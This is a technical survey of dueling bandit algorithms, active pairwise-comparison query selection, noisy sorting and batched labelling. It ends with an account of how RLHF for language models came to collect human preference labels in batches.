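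In simulations with γ = 1.3, Beat-the-Mean's regret grew in proportion to the number of arms, while Interleaved Filter's grew faster. But Beat-the-Mean's regret guarantee includes a factor of γ⁷, which is 17 when γ is 1.5. The number of labels guaranteed to be enough rises with γ⁶. To find one of six arms within five percentage points of the best, with 95% confidence, the formula allows for up to 300,000 recorded duels per arm when γ is 1 and 3.9 million when it is 1.5. These are worst-case figures, and Yue and Joachims suspected that the algorithm could work with much narrower margins in practice.

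*Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem* (Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues, 2013) reports much larger values of γ in another set of ranking functions, 4.85 for a group of 16 and 47.3 for all 64. At these values the factor γ⁷ is about 63,000 and 500 billion, so the bound has no practical use. The learner also has to know γ in advance. If it sets γ too low, it may settle on the wrong arm, and if it sets γ too high, it wastes comparisons.

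### Four definitions of the best arm

If preferences need not follow an order, it is no longer obvious which arm is best. Suppose users choose between three versions of a text. B and C are the same, except that C contains a slip that stands out when the two are side by side. A is in a different style, on which opinion is almost evenly divided. The preferences might be:

- A over B, 55%
- A over C, 55%
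- B over C, 95%

A is the Condorcet winner, the arm that wins more than half of its duels with every other arm. B is the Borda winner, the arm with the highest average win rate against the others. B's win rate averages (45% + 95%) / 2 = 70%, against 55% for A and 25% for C. Strong transitivity would require A to beat C at least 95% of the time, and the relaxed version holds only if γ is at least 9.

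Zoghi and colleagues preferred the Condorcet winner to the Borda winner because users offered both would choose the Condorcet winner, and their results against other arms would then not matter. This argument is weaker when the Condorcet winner's lead is tiny. Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, give an extreme case in which one arm beats every other arm 50.1% of the time, while a second arm beats all but the first 100% of the time. They concede that the second arm, the Borda winner, may be more appropriate in this case.

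The Borda winner can also be easier to find. In the three-text example, telling an average of 70% from one of 55% takes about 80 comparisons per arm, while confirming that A beats B and C takes about 385 per pair, by the same normal approximation. However, the Borda winner depends on which other arms are available. If the company withdraws C, A becomes the Borda winner as well.

A Bradley–Terry reward model fitted to the same number of comparisons for each pair would also rank B first, because with balanced data it ranks outputs by total wins. If most of the comparisons were between A and B, it could rank A first. The choice of queries can therefore change which output the learner ranks first when preferences do not fit the model.

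There may also be no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of users rank three arms in the order A, B, C, another third in the order B, C, A, and the rest in the order C, A, B. Each person's ranking is consistent, but two thirds of users prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. An algorithm that looks for an arm that beats all the others may never reach a decision.

A Copeland winner is an arm that beats the largest number of other arms. At least one always exists, but when three arms beat each other in a cycle, all three tie with one win each. The Copeland score also does not depend on the size of each win, so winning 51% of comparisons against another arm counts as much as winning 99%.

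A von Neumann winner is a set of probabilities for picking arms at random so that the pick wins, on average, at least half of its duels against any single arm. In the cycle, it gives each arm a probability of one third. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) introduces the idea, shows that such a winner always exists, and also allows the best arm to depend on a context. *Duelling Bandits with Weak Regret in Adversarial Environments* (2018) describes the winner as the solution to a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. A learner that adopts it may have to keep varying its output, because every arm may lose to some other arm more than half the time.

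How often real preferences have a Condorcet winner depends on the arms. Zoghi and colleagues took groups of every size from their 64 ranking functions and found that, at each size, more than 97% of the groups had one, while the share with a total order fell rapidly as groups grew. A group can have a Condorcet winner even if there are cycles among its other arms. But *Copeland Dueling Bandits* (Zoghi, Karnin and colleagues, 2015) points to other search data in which problems without a Condorcet winner arise regularly, and to realistic cases in which the chance of having one falls quickly as the number of arms grows.

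### Relative UCB

Relative UCB, from Zoghi and colleagues' 2013 paper, requires only a Condorcet winner. It keeps an optimistic estimate for each ordered pair of arms,

u(i, j) = (i's share of wins against j) + √(α ln t / n),

where n is the number of duels between i and j, t is the current round and α is a constant above 1/2. A pair with no duels gets a high value, and u(i, i) is always 1/2. Each round has four steps:

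1. Calculate u for every ordered pair.
2. Find the arms that could still be the Condorcet winner, meaning those with u of at least 1/2 against every other arm. Pick one at random as the champion. If there are none, pick any arm.
3. Pick as challenger the arm with the highest u against the champion. The champion itself takes part with its value of 1/2.
4. Duel the two arms and record the result.

After 1,000 duels in the three-text example, with α = 0.51, A might have won 165 of 300 duels with B and 220 of 400 with C, and B might have won 285 of 300 with C. C's optimistic estimate against B is then about 0.16, so C cannot become champion, but A and B still can. If A is champion, the challenger is B, whose estimate against A is 0.56, compared with 0.54 for C and 0.50 for A itself. If B is champion, the challenger is A, at 0.66. Either way, the next duel is between A and B, and their comparison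 will determine which of them is the Condorcet winner.

The algorithm duels A against itself only when the estimates of both B and C against A have fallen below 1/2. With leads of 0.05, this takes roughly 1,700 duels per pair. If the algorithm then goes a long time without testing those pairs, the growth in ln t raises their estimates above 1/2, and it tests them again. It therefore does not need the number of rounds in advance, unlike Interleaved Filter and Beat-the-Mean.

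Zoghi and colleagues tested Relative UCB on groups of 16, 32 and 64 ranking functions for up to 4.5 million rounds. In the long run, its regret was a fifth to a tenth that of Condorcet SAVAGE, which compares random pairs and drops clear losers, and it reached higher accuracy in about a fifth as much time. However, the researchers simulated the users by applying a click model to 4,000 interleaved lists for each pair and drawing duel outcomes from the resulting win rates. The experiment therefore tested how well the algorithm handles an untidy preference matrix, but not whether people would answer consistently over millions of rounds.

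### Double Thompson Sampling

Wu and Liu adapted Thompson sampling to the same problem by keeping a Beta distribution for each pair's win rate. Their algorithm first excludes arms that are unlikely to be a Copeland winner. It then draws a win rate for every pair and picks the remaining arm that beats the most others in that draw. To choose the second arm, it draws new win rates for the other arms against the first and picks the arm with the highest, excluding those already known to beat the first.

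The first arm is also a candidate in the second choice, with its value fixed at 1/2, so the algorithm can settle on dueling the best arm against itself. The exclusions matter in the extreme case above. The true Condorcet winner leads by only 0.1 percentage points, so in almost every draw it would beat fewer arms than the arm that wins by a wide margin against most of the others. Without the exclusions, the algorithm could keep picking the wrong arm for a long time.

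In simulations with five ranking functions, Double Thompson Sampling had much lower regret than earlier algorithms when a Condorcet winner existed. When there was none, a version with a better tie-breaking rule had less than 10% of the regret of Copeland Confidence Bound (Zoghi et al., 2015). Wu and Liu also found that their algorithm performed well when answers arrived late and in batches, so it depends less on quick raters.

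### Reusing ordinary bandit algorithms

Ailon, Karnin and Joachims (2014), in *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits*, asked whether dueling bandits need special algorithms at all. They assumed that each arm has a hidden average reward μ between 0 and 1, and that

P(user prefers a to b) = (1 + μ(a) − μ(b)) / 2.

If b stays the same, or comes from a fixed random mix of arms, the arm with the highest μ also wins the most duels. An ordinary algorithm such as UCB1 can then choose the other arm and treat a win as a reward of 1 and a loss as 0. However, a difference of Δ between two rewards becomes a difference of only Δ/2 between two win rates, so telling the arms apart takes about four times as many answers as it would with yes-or-no ratings that averaged μ.

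The difficulty is where to find a suitable opponent. A fixed poor opponent would produce regret in every round, while an opponent that keeps improving would change the rewards that the ordinary algorithm sees. Ailon and colleagues proposed three ways around this:

- Doubler works in stages, each twice as long as the last. One arm comes from an ordinary bandit algorithm, and the other is a random pick from that algorithm's choices in the previous stage. The opponent stays fixed within a stage and improves between stages. This adds a factor of order log T when the ordinary algorithm's regret is logarithmic, but it works even with infinitely many arms.
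- MultiSBM runs K copies of the ordinary algorithm, one for each possible opponent. The arm that a copy picks becomes the opponent in the next round. With a slightly adjusted UCB1, the regret in the long run is comparable to that of UCB1 on an ordinary bandit problem.
- Sparring runs two copies against each other. The copy whose arm wins receives a reward of 1, and the other receives 0.

Ailon and colleagues could not prove a bound for Sparring in this setting, because each copy learns from an opponent that is also changing, and the two might get stuck on poor arms together. Sparring still had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated problems, each with six arms and up to 32,000 rounds. One of these problems used the arXiv matrix, which does not fit the formula for hidden rewards.

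### What weaker assumptions cost

The table compares how regret grows for algorithms that assume less and less about preferences. It omits constants and, in all but the first two rows, the size of the leads, which can differ greatly between problems.

| Assumption | Algorithm | Order of regret |
|---|---|---|
| Total order, strong transitivity, triangle inequality | Interleaved Filter | K log T / ε |
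| Total order, relaxed transitivity and triangle inequality for the best arm | Beat-the-Mean | γ⁷ K log T / ε |
| A Condorcet winner | Relative UCB | K² + K log T |
| A Condorcet winner | RMED | K log T |
| No exact ties | Copeland Confidence Bound | K² + K log T |
| No exact ties | Scalable Copeland Bandits | K log K log T |
| No exact ties | Double Thompson Sampling | K² log T |

In the long run, a learner that assumes only a Condorcet winner can achieve regret as low as one that also assumes a total order. *Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (Komiyama, Honda and colleagues, 2015) derives the lowest regret that any good algorithm can achieve as T becomes very large, and presents RMED, the first algorithm to reach it. According to Busa-Fekete and colleagues, adding the assumption of a total order does not lower this limit. *Copeland Dueling Bandit Problem*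 (Komiyama, Honda and Nakagawa, 2016) derives the corresponding limit for Copeland winners and gives an algorithm that reaches it.

The disadvantage of weaker assumptions is clearer early on, in the K² terms. Without an order to rely on, the learner may have to try most pairs of arms, and there are 2,016 pairs among 64 arms and 19,900 among 200. Bing was running about 200 experiments a day at the time. Zoghi and colleagues calculate that with 200 arms, T would have to exceed the age of the universe in nanoseconds before K log T became significant next to K². A guarantee about very large T is therefore of little help to a company that pays for each label.

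Scalable Copeland Bandits removes the K² term. To test an arm, it picks a random opponent and repeats that duel until the winner is clear, then gives the arm a reward of 1 for a win or 0 for a loss. An ordinary bandit algorithm uses these rewards to find the arm that beats the most others. However, the method may use many comparisons to settle a near tie between two poor arms. Copeland Confidence Bound can detect that such a tie does not matter, and it usually does better when there are few arms.

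Double Thompson Sampling's bound improves to order K log T + K² log log T when there is a Condorcet winner and no two arms are tied in certain comparisons. The algorithm's good results in simulations suggest that the general bound is too loose, and Wu and Liu think so too.

A learner can look for a Borda winner without assuming anything about order or cycles. It can treat the result of a duel with a random opponent as a reward for the arm it is testing, and Busa-Fekete and colleagues report that the number of comparisons needed to find an arm close to the best grows only in proportion to K. However, the Borda winner may not be the Condorcet winner. In the three-text example, the learner would choose a version even though 55% of users prefer A to it.

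Ranking all the arms can take many more comparisons than finding a single winner. Busa-Fekete and colleagues describe results from 2017 showing that, under strong transitivity alone, a learner can find a nearly best arm with order K comparisons but needs order K² to rank all the arms approximately. If the triangle inequality also holds, a ranking takes only order K log K, apart from smaller factors. For 1,000 outputs, K² is a million and K log K is about 7,000. Under transitivity alone, the top output might always beat the bottom one while every other pair is evenly split, and the learner could find the one informative pair only by trying pairs one after another. The triangle inequality rules this out, because such a large lead would also have to appear in comparisons with the outputs in between.

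## Choosing which question to ask next, 2011–2024

When paid raters compare outputs in private, a learner does not have to avoid poor pairs as a dueling bandit algorithm does, so it can choose each query solely for how informative the answer is likely to be. Researchers call this active learning, or active query selection. It can cut the number of comparisons fiftyfold or more when answers are perfectly consistent. With real raters the reduction is smaller and sometimes disappears, partly because the most informative comparisons are often the hardest for people to judge.

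### Sorting with consistent answers

Suppose a rater has a fixed ranking of 1,000 outputs in mind and never makes a mistake. Asking about every pair would take 499,500 comparisons. A learner that waits for each answer before choosing the next pair can build the ranking one output at a time. It compares each new output with the middle of the ranking so far, then with the middle of the half where the new output belongs, and so on until only one place is left. The last output takes at most 10 comparisons and the whole ranking at most 8,977. The usual estimate for sorting n items, n log₂ n, gives about 10,000.

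If the new output beats the middle one, it also beats everything ranked below the middle one, so the learner can skip those comparisons. No method can skip many more questions than this. There are 1,000 × 999 × … × 1 possible orders, and no yes-or-no question is guaranteed to rule out more than half of those remaining, so every method needs at least 8,530 answers for some rankings.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, got below this limit by assuming more about the items. They assumed that each item has a known position in a space of d dimensions, and that the rater prefers whichever item is closer to an ideal point unknown to the learner. They compared this to an eye test, where there are millions of possible prescriptions but the doctor needs only a handful of "better or worse?" questions, presumably because lenses differ in only a few ways.

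On a flat map, each answer shows which side of the line halfway between two items the ideal point is on. The algorithm adds items in random order and asks about a pair only if its halfway line crosses the region where the ideal point could still be, because otherwise the earlier answers already imply the result. Once the learner has ranked k items, that region is usually so small that a given line crosses it with probability of order d/k². A new item could be compared with any of the k ranked items, so the learner asks about d/k questions on average when adding it, and the total for n items is of order d log n.

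For 1,000 items on a flat map, only about 125 billion rankings are possible, so the minimum number of answers needed falls from 8,530 to 37. In simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never asked more than twice the minimum number of questions. Choosing pairs at random loses nearly all of this advantage. Even after asking about a random half of the pairs, a learner would have at most a one-in-four chance of identifying the exact ranking. The d log n figure is an average over all possible rankings, but some arrangements of items can require almost one question per item.

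### What noise does to the count

Raters do make mistakes. A useful measure here is the uncertainty of a yes-or-no answer in bits,

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 1 for a fair coin toss and 0 for a certainty. *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting* (2023) considers raters who get each comparison wrong with the same probability p, independently of their other answers. For long lists, sorting then takes at least

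1 / (1 − H(p)) + 1 / ((1 − 2p) log₂((1 − p)/p))

times n log₂ n comparisons. The multiplier is 2.3 when 10% of answers are wrong and 6.6 when 25% are. For 1,000 items, that means roughly 23,000 and 65,000 comparisons.

These figures are optimistic for human raters, who make more mistakes on close calls. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater's choice between two neighbours in a ranking can be almost random. If people preferred each item to the next by only 55 to 45, checking the 999 neighbouring pairs at 738 answers each would take about 737,000 answers, more than one for every possible pair of items.

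A learner may need only the best few items. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, analysed an algorithm that finds the top k of n items. An item's score is its average win rate against the others, and the Borda winner is the item with the highest score.

1. Compare each undecided item with a random other item, and update its share of wins.
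2. Accept an item into the top group if its share is clearly above that of the best item below the cut-off. Reject it if its share is clearly below that of the worst item above the cut-off.
3. Repeat with the items that remain undecided, using a margin for "clearly" that shrinks as comparisons accumulate.

A non-adaptive learner, which fixes its queries in advance, needs on the order of

n log n / (s_k − s_{k+1})²

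comparisons, where s_k and s_{k+1} are the scores just above and just below the cut-off. It gives every item the attention that the closest decision requires. The adaptive algorithm needs, apart from logarithmic factors,

Σ 1/(s_i − s_{k+1})² over the top k, plus Σ 1/(s_k − s_i)² over the rest,

so an item far from the cut-off costs very little. Take 100 items with evenly spaced scores and a search for the top ten. In units of one over the squared spacing, the adaptive total is 3.2 and the non-adaptive total is 100, before logarithmic factors. Adaptivity therefore saves a factor of about 31. Almost two thirds of the adaptive learner's comparisons go to the two items on either side of the cut-off.

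If the top ten items all share one score and the other 90 share a lower one, every term in the sums is the same and adaptive selection needs almost as many answers as non-adaptive selection. A company's gain therefore depends on the spread of its outputs' scores, which it may not know beforehand. Heckel and colleagues looked at two online surveys, one on New York City's environment and one on education, in which people had chosen between pairs of policy proposals. From the spread of scores, they concluded that adaptive selection would have needed far fewer answers, though they did not run an adaptive survey.

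They also found that knowing the Bradley–Terry model holds reduces the number of comparisons by at most a logarithmic factor, provided that no pair has a win rate near 0 or 1. The model can help much more when answers are nearly certain. A method based on sorting can then find the best of n items with on the order of n log n comparisons, while their own algorithm needs on the order of n² log n because it keeps drawing random opponents. But in simulations with ten items, methods that relied on an ordering, including Beat-the-Mean, often failed once the researchers replaced some of the Bradley–Terry win rates with random numbers, while their own algorithm remained accurate.

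### How much one comparison can teach

Heckel and colleagues' algorithm chooses one item to test but picks the item it is compared with at random. An algorithm that chooses both must estimate how useful a comparison would be before anyone has judged the pair.

Write σ(g) for the Bradley–Terry probability that a rater prefers the first output when the gap between the two rewards is g. Let y be 1 if the rater prefers the first output and 0 otherwise. The log-likelihood of the answer is

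y ln σ(g) + (1 − y) ln(1 − σ(g)),

and its slope with respect to g is y − σ(g). The variance of that slope, known as the Fisher information, measures how much an answer is likely to reveal about g. It equals

σ(g)(1 − σ(g)).

After n comparisons, the standard error of the estimated gap is roughly one over the square root of n times this quantity. The table compares this error with the number of comparisons needed for a different goal, finding out which output people prefer, calculated from Hoeffding's inequality as before.

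| Reward gap | Expected split | Information per answer | Answers to measure the gap to ±0.1 (one standard error) | Answers to tell which is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50:50 | 0.25 | 400 | no number is enough |
| 0.2 | 55:45 | 0.248 | 404 | about 740 |
| 2 | 88:12 | 0.105 | 952 | 13 |
| 10 | 99.995:0.005 | 0.00005 | 2.2 million | 8 |

With a reward gap of 10, raters would choose the worse output about once in 22,000 comparisons, so further answers reveal almost nothing about how much better the other output is. This effect, called saturation, also puts very large constants into some regret bounds. It does no harm if the learner only has to choose between these two outputs, but it is a problem for a reward model, which has to estimate the size of gaps to predict preferences between outputs that nobody has compared.

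The table seems to suggest that a reward model should always learn from the closest pairs. But two identical outputs have a gap of exactly 0 and teach nothing about what raters value. Suppose the reward is w times some feature of the output, such as its accuracy, and the two outputs differ by z in that feature. The gap is then wz, and the information about w is

z² σ(wz)(1 − σ(wz)).

If w is 1, this is 0 when z is 0, peaks at 0.44 when z is about 2.4, and falls to 0.005 when z is 10. At the peak, raters prefer the better output 92% of the time, so the best question is fairly easy. With several features, the learner can also look for pairs whose differences offset each other, such as a much more accurate answer and a much clearer one. Such a pair reveals how a rater weighs accuracy against clarity, but may be very hard to judge.

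### Disagreement among plausible models

The best value of z depends on w, which the learner is still trying to find out. It can deal with this by keeping a set of plausible reward models, each with a probability, and asking how much an answer would be expected to narrow them down. This quantity is the expected information gain:

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction).

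The first term is the learner's uncertainty about what the rater will say. The second is the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the right model, because the rater's answers are partly random. In the table, two models are equally plausible, and each predicts the probability that the rater prefers the first output.

| Predictions | Learner's uncertainty (bits) | Rater's own uncertainty (bits) | Expected gain (bits) |
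|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 | 0.469 | 0.531 |
| 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.722 | 0.675 | 0.047 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1 | 0.993 | 0.007 |

A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, chooses the query whose answer the learner is least able to predict. *A Survey on Cost Types, Interaction Schemes, and Annotator Performance Models* (Herde, Huseljic and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the simplest measure of a query's usefulness. The rule cannot distinguish the first two rows, because the average prediction is 0.5 in both. In the first row, both models predict that the rater has no preference, so the answer will not favour either model. In the second, their predictions differ greatly, and one answer will usually show which model is right.

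### Easy questions and revealing ones

Robotics researchers ran into this problem with a method called volume removal, which picks the question expected to rule out the most hypotheses. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a household robot learning how fast to move when it reaches for a plate. If any speed up to 10 metres per second seems equally likely to be right, volume removal would have the user choose between 4.9 and 5.1. A correct answer would halve the possibilities, but nobody can see the difference between those two speeds.

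They proved that volume removal gives its highest score to a question that shows the same movement twice. Volume removal had worked in practice only because the search for a question usually stopped before finding that one. Expected information gain gives such a question zero. Among questions on which the plausible models disagree equally, it favours those the rater can answer confidently.

Bıyık and colleagues compared the two methods on four simulated tasks with 100 simulated users, and the robot learned faster with information gain on all of them. They then tested both the effort of answering and the quality of the learned behaviour with small groups of people, 15 for a driving task and a throwing task, both simulated, and 12 for a task with a real robot arm. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each question. People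 found the information-gain questions easier on all three tasks. On the driving and throwing tasks, they also preferred the behaviour that the robot had learned from those questions.

*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) seems to support the opposite conclusion. It studies a learner that watches someone make decisions and cannot choose the questions. For example, an emergency doctor must decide whether to treat patients for a heart attack. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of c, and failing to treat a sick one incurs a loss of 1 − c. The doctor minimizes expected loss by treating whenever the probability of a heart attack is at least c, so c expresses the doctor's preference between the two mistakes.

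If every test were perfect, all doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c, and no number of observations could reveal it. With uncertain cases, the learner can find the probability at which the doctor starts to treat. To estimate c to within ε with a failure probability of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions, where p_c is the density of cases around the threshold. If every probability is equally common, p_c is 1, and estimating c to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes 74 decisions. If cases near the threshold are a fifth as common, it takes 369. These counts assume a doctor who applies the threshold perfectly.

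Laidlaw and Russell discuss the apparent conflict with Bıyık and colleagues, and see a trade-off between how easy a decision is for a person and how well it identifies that person's preferences. They accept that decisions near a person's threshold are probably the hardest to make, but show that a learner must see such decisions to identify the preference exactly.

The two results fit together because a learner that chooses its cases can start with questions that are both easy and informative, but later has to ask about close calls. With no idea of c, it might first ask about a patient with a 50% chance of a heart attack. Doctors with thresholds of 10% and 90% would both find this easy, and they would answer differently. The learner then asks about 25% or 75%, and keeps halving the range. Four consistent answers are enough to estimate c to within 0.05, compared with the 74 decisions above.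 But the fourth case is within about six percentage points of the doctor's own threshold, where hesitation is most likely. The information-gain table shows the same pattern. Once the remaining models predict 0.55 and 0.45, an answer gives about a seventieth as much information as it did when they predicted 0.9 and 0.1.

Bıyık and colleagues decide when to stop asking questions by subtracting a penalty from each question's expected gain and stopping when no question has a positive balance. With a penalty of 0.02 bits, for example, the learner would ask the second and third questions in the table but not the fourth. The penalty can vary by question. Herde and colleagues note that traditional active learning assumes a single annotator who knows every answer, never tires and charges the same for hard and easy questions. Real annotators make mistakes, and may be reluctant to answer when they are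 tired or the query is complex.

### Noise in the answer and noise in the preference

Expected information gain is only as good as its model of how people answer. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests what happens when that model is wrong. Its motivating example is deciding which of two patients should receive a kidney, given features such as years on the waiting list and number of dependants. In one study it cites, participants answered some of these comparisons repeatedly on different days, and for certain pairs they departed from their own majority choice 10–18% of the time.

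The experiments used simulated people, who assigned a weight to each feature and preferred the patient with the higher total. The learner asked up to 50 questions, and the researchers then measured how often it correctly predicted the person's choice in 1,000 new comparisons. They compared random queries with two active methods. One used expected information gain, and the other chose the pair closest to the learner's current dividing line between the two answers.

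Under response noise, the simulated person has fixed weights but adds a random error to the difference between the two totals. Choosing queries by information gain beat choosing them at random even when this noise was large, and in one case it was ahead after only 20 comparisons. The method that chose the closest pair lost its advantage as the noise grew, presumably because a small error can reverse the answer when the two totals are close.

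Under preference noise, the person's feature weights vary slightly at random from question to question. Both active methods then did about as well as random queries at almost every noise level. Response noise is the same size for every pair, so a learner can largely avoid its effect by choosing patients who differ a lot. That strategy probably fails under preference noise because the error in the total is the sum of each weight's fluctuation times the difference in that feature, so it grows with the differences.

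When a simulated person who weighed ten features switched to new weights after 20 or 30 questions, the active methods did no better than random queries, and sometimes worse, because they were still choosing questions based on outdated answers. Active selection also lost most of its advantage when the person followed if-then rules but the learner assumed a weighted sum. Because the people were simulated, the experiments show which kinds of inconsistency are harmful, but not how common each kind is among real raters.

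### Mistakes that repeat

Repeating a question reduces noise only if the answers are independent. If each answer has a 20% chance of being wrong, the majority of 15 independent answers is wrong only about 0.4% of the time, but one person who repeats the same answer 15 times is still wrong 20% of the time. Jamieson and Nowak call these repeated mistakes persistent errors. They point out that no algorithm can reliably recover an exact ranking when errors are persistent, because swapping two neighbouring items in a ranking changes the answer to only one question.

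The learner can still check whether a is better than b by asking the rater to compare each of them with a third item, c. If the rater prefers a to c and c to b, that counts as a vote for a. Many such votes can outweigh one mistaken answer if enough items lie between a and b, but there may be none between close neighbours.

Jamieson and Nowak tried this on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were. For each sound, the algorithm had to rank the others by similarity to it. Using a two-dimensional map of the sounds, it needed only 14.5% of the possible comparisons, but its ranking contradicted people's judgements on 31% of pairs, compared with 50% for random guessing. The map itself contradicted them on 23%, so skipping most of the comparisons added only eight percentage points of error. However, the researchers had made the map from the similarity judgements, and the 14.5% does not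 include the judgements needed to make it.

Mark Braverman and Elchanan Mossel's *Noisy Sorting Without Resampling* (2007) shows how closely a learner can recover the true ranking of n items without repeating any question. Each comparison has a fixed answer that is more likely right than wrong, and the learner looks for the ranking that contradicts the fewest answers. With high probability, every item in that ranking is within order log n places of its true position, and the average displacement stays bounded as n grows. A version of the method needs only order n log n comparisons. Its guaranteed running time is far less practical, because the exponent grows with 1/γ⁴, where γ is how far the chance of a right answer exceeds one half. At a 20% error rate, 1/γ⁴ is already about 120.

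This approach works because mistakes on different pairs tend to be inconsistent with each other. Braverman and Mossel's proofs allow some dependence between answers, as long as each answer remains more likely right than wrong whatever the others are. A rater who always prefers the longer text violates this condition. Such a rater's answers may be perfectly consistent, and comparisons with third items will only confirm the wrong ranking.

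### Asking in batches

Most of the reductions in the number of questions described so far depend on the learner seeing each answer before it asks the next question. A labelling company is more likely to send out thousands of comparisons at once and return the answers days later. But a learner can get most of the benefit by adapting its questions only a few times.

Suppose the learner wants to place a new output in a ranking of 1,023, and answers are consistent. In a single round, the learner has to compare the new output with all 1,023. With two rounds, the learner can first compare the new output with 31 evenly spaced outputs, which narrows its place to a block of 31, and then with every output in that block.

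| Rounds | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 62 |
| 5 | 15 |
| 10 | 10 |

The second round removes 94% of the comparisons. The last five rounds save only five more.

Arpit Agarwal, Shivani Agarwal, Sepehr Assadi and Sanjeev Khanna proved in 2017 that a few rounds are also enough when answers are noisy. A learner can find the k best of n options in about log* n rounds and still match the worst-case label count of a fully adaptive learner. Here log* n is the number of times one must take the logarithm of n to reach 1 or less. It is 4 for 1,000 options and at most 5 for any number that could arise in practice.

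In the worst case, though, adaptivity saves little to begin with. It saves most when some options are far from the cut-off and others are close to it, because the learner can drop the far ones early. One way to do this in batches is to review the undecided options when each has had 8 comparisons in total, then 16, 32 and so on. An option that needed m comparisons then gets at most about 2m, and reaching 8,192 comparisons per option takes 11 rounds. If the total quadruples between reviews instead, the learner needs only 6 rounds, but an option may get up to four times as many comparisons as it needed.

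## How language models came to be trained on human feedback in batches, 2017–2023

Companies that train language models on human feedback work in batches, mostly for practical reasons. They send raters a large set of comparisons, update the model, and then collect another set on the updated model's responses. They have seldom chosen individual comparisons by how much the model would learn from the answers. An influential earlier system for robots and games did choose them that way, with mixed results.

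### RLHF as a bandit problem

RLHF for language models has the same structure as the translation experiments. The prompt is the context, the whole response is one arm, and the exchange then ends. The model writes the response in small pieces called tokens, which the training algorithm can treat as separate steps. But the reward arrives only when the response is complete, with no discount for length, so we can treat the whole text as a single choice. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, uses the term "bandit environment" for this setup. Since raters compare responses instead of scoring them, learning from their comparisons is a contextual dueling bandit problem, a dueling bandit problem in which the best arm depends on the context.

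Conversation fits this description less well. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), people chatted with models built by the AI company Anthropic. At each turn the person picked one of two responses and the conversation continued from it, so each choice also determined the next context. For part of the data, people tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one. These conversations became more harmful as they went on, and after the first turn the data contained little information about what a good answer to a harmful request looks like. Some of the resulting models recommended therapy whenever a user showed any displeasure, and none learned to explain what was wrong with a request.

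A second difference is that the language model's rewards come from a reward model, not directly from raters. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained each policy on 2 million responses but used at most 60,000 human answers. Trying out bad responses during that training uses only computing time, because nobody has to read them. Only the reward model needs human answers, and these are scarce, so the developer has to choose which responses to show the raters.

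### Choosing queries by disagreement

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to control simulated robots and play Atari games without showing them the programmed score. A contractor watched two clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better, usually within 3 to 5 seconds. The reward model predicted these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, using the reward summed over each clip. The researchers assumed that 10% of answers were random, so even the clearest pair would get a wrong answer 5% of the time.

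Labelling, fitting the reward model and training the agent all ran at the same time. To choose queries, the system did the following:

1. Fit three reward models, each to a different random resample of the comparisons so far.
2. Draw ten times as many pairs of clips as the person would see.
3. Predict the person's answer to each pair with each of the three models.
4. Send the person the pairs on which the predictions varied most.

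*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) defines disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that favour the first clip. With three models, this can take only two values, 0 if they all agree and 2/9 if one differs. The variance of the predicted probabilities is a finer measure. For the four pairs of predictions used earlier to illustrate expected information gain, variance and information gain give the same ranking.

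With 700 human answers per task, the robots did nearly as well as agents that learned from the true score. The agents that played Atari games learned from 5,500 answers per game, and their results were more uneven. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, a task with no programmed score, from 900 answers given in less than an hour.

Christiano and colleagues then repeated the training with randomly chosen queries, and found that choosing by disagreement had worsened performance on some tasks. The answers in this test came from a program that always preferred the clip with the higher true score, so careless raters cannot explain the result. The researchers called their measure a crude approximation, and thought it would be better to choose queries by the expected value of the information.

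*Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a later dissertation on these mixed results, found that the benefit of active selection over random queries depends on two properties that vary strongly with the environment and task. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) selects queries by disagreement in all its robotics experiments, because this method had reliably led to the best policies in an earlier comparison. A developer with a new task therefore cannot assume that selecting queries by disagreement will reduce the number of labels needed.

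There was also little money to save. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 answers about Atari clips would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing. Judging text takes longer than the few seconds needed for a clip. To compare two summaries, for example, a rater also has to read the original post.

### From continuous labelling to batches

Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Raters from the labelling company Scale AI saw four continuations of a text and picked the best, which spread the effort of reading the text over more options. In the online version, the researchers retrained the reward model 19 times while training the policy. The software kept at least 1,000 questions waiting for raters and paused the policy's training if the raters fell behind.

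Online collection made no difference when the task was to write in a given style, but in summarization, raters preferred the online model's summaries to the offline model's about two thirds of the time. Even so, Ziegler and colleagues advised against fully online collection. A bug in labelling, reward modelling or policy training would stop all three, and it was hard to test one part while the others kept changing. By the time Scale had identified a poor rater, some of that person's answers might already have been used to train the reward model.

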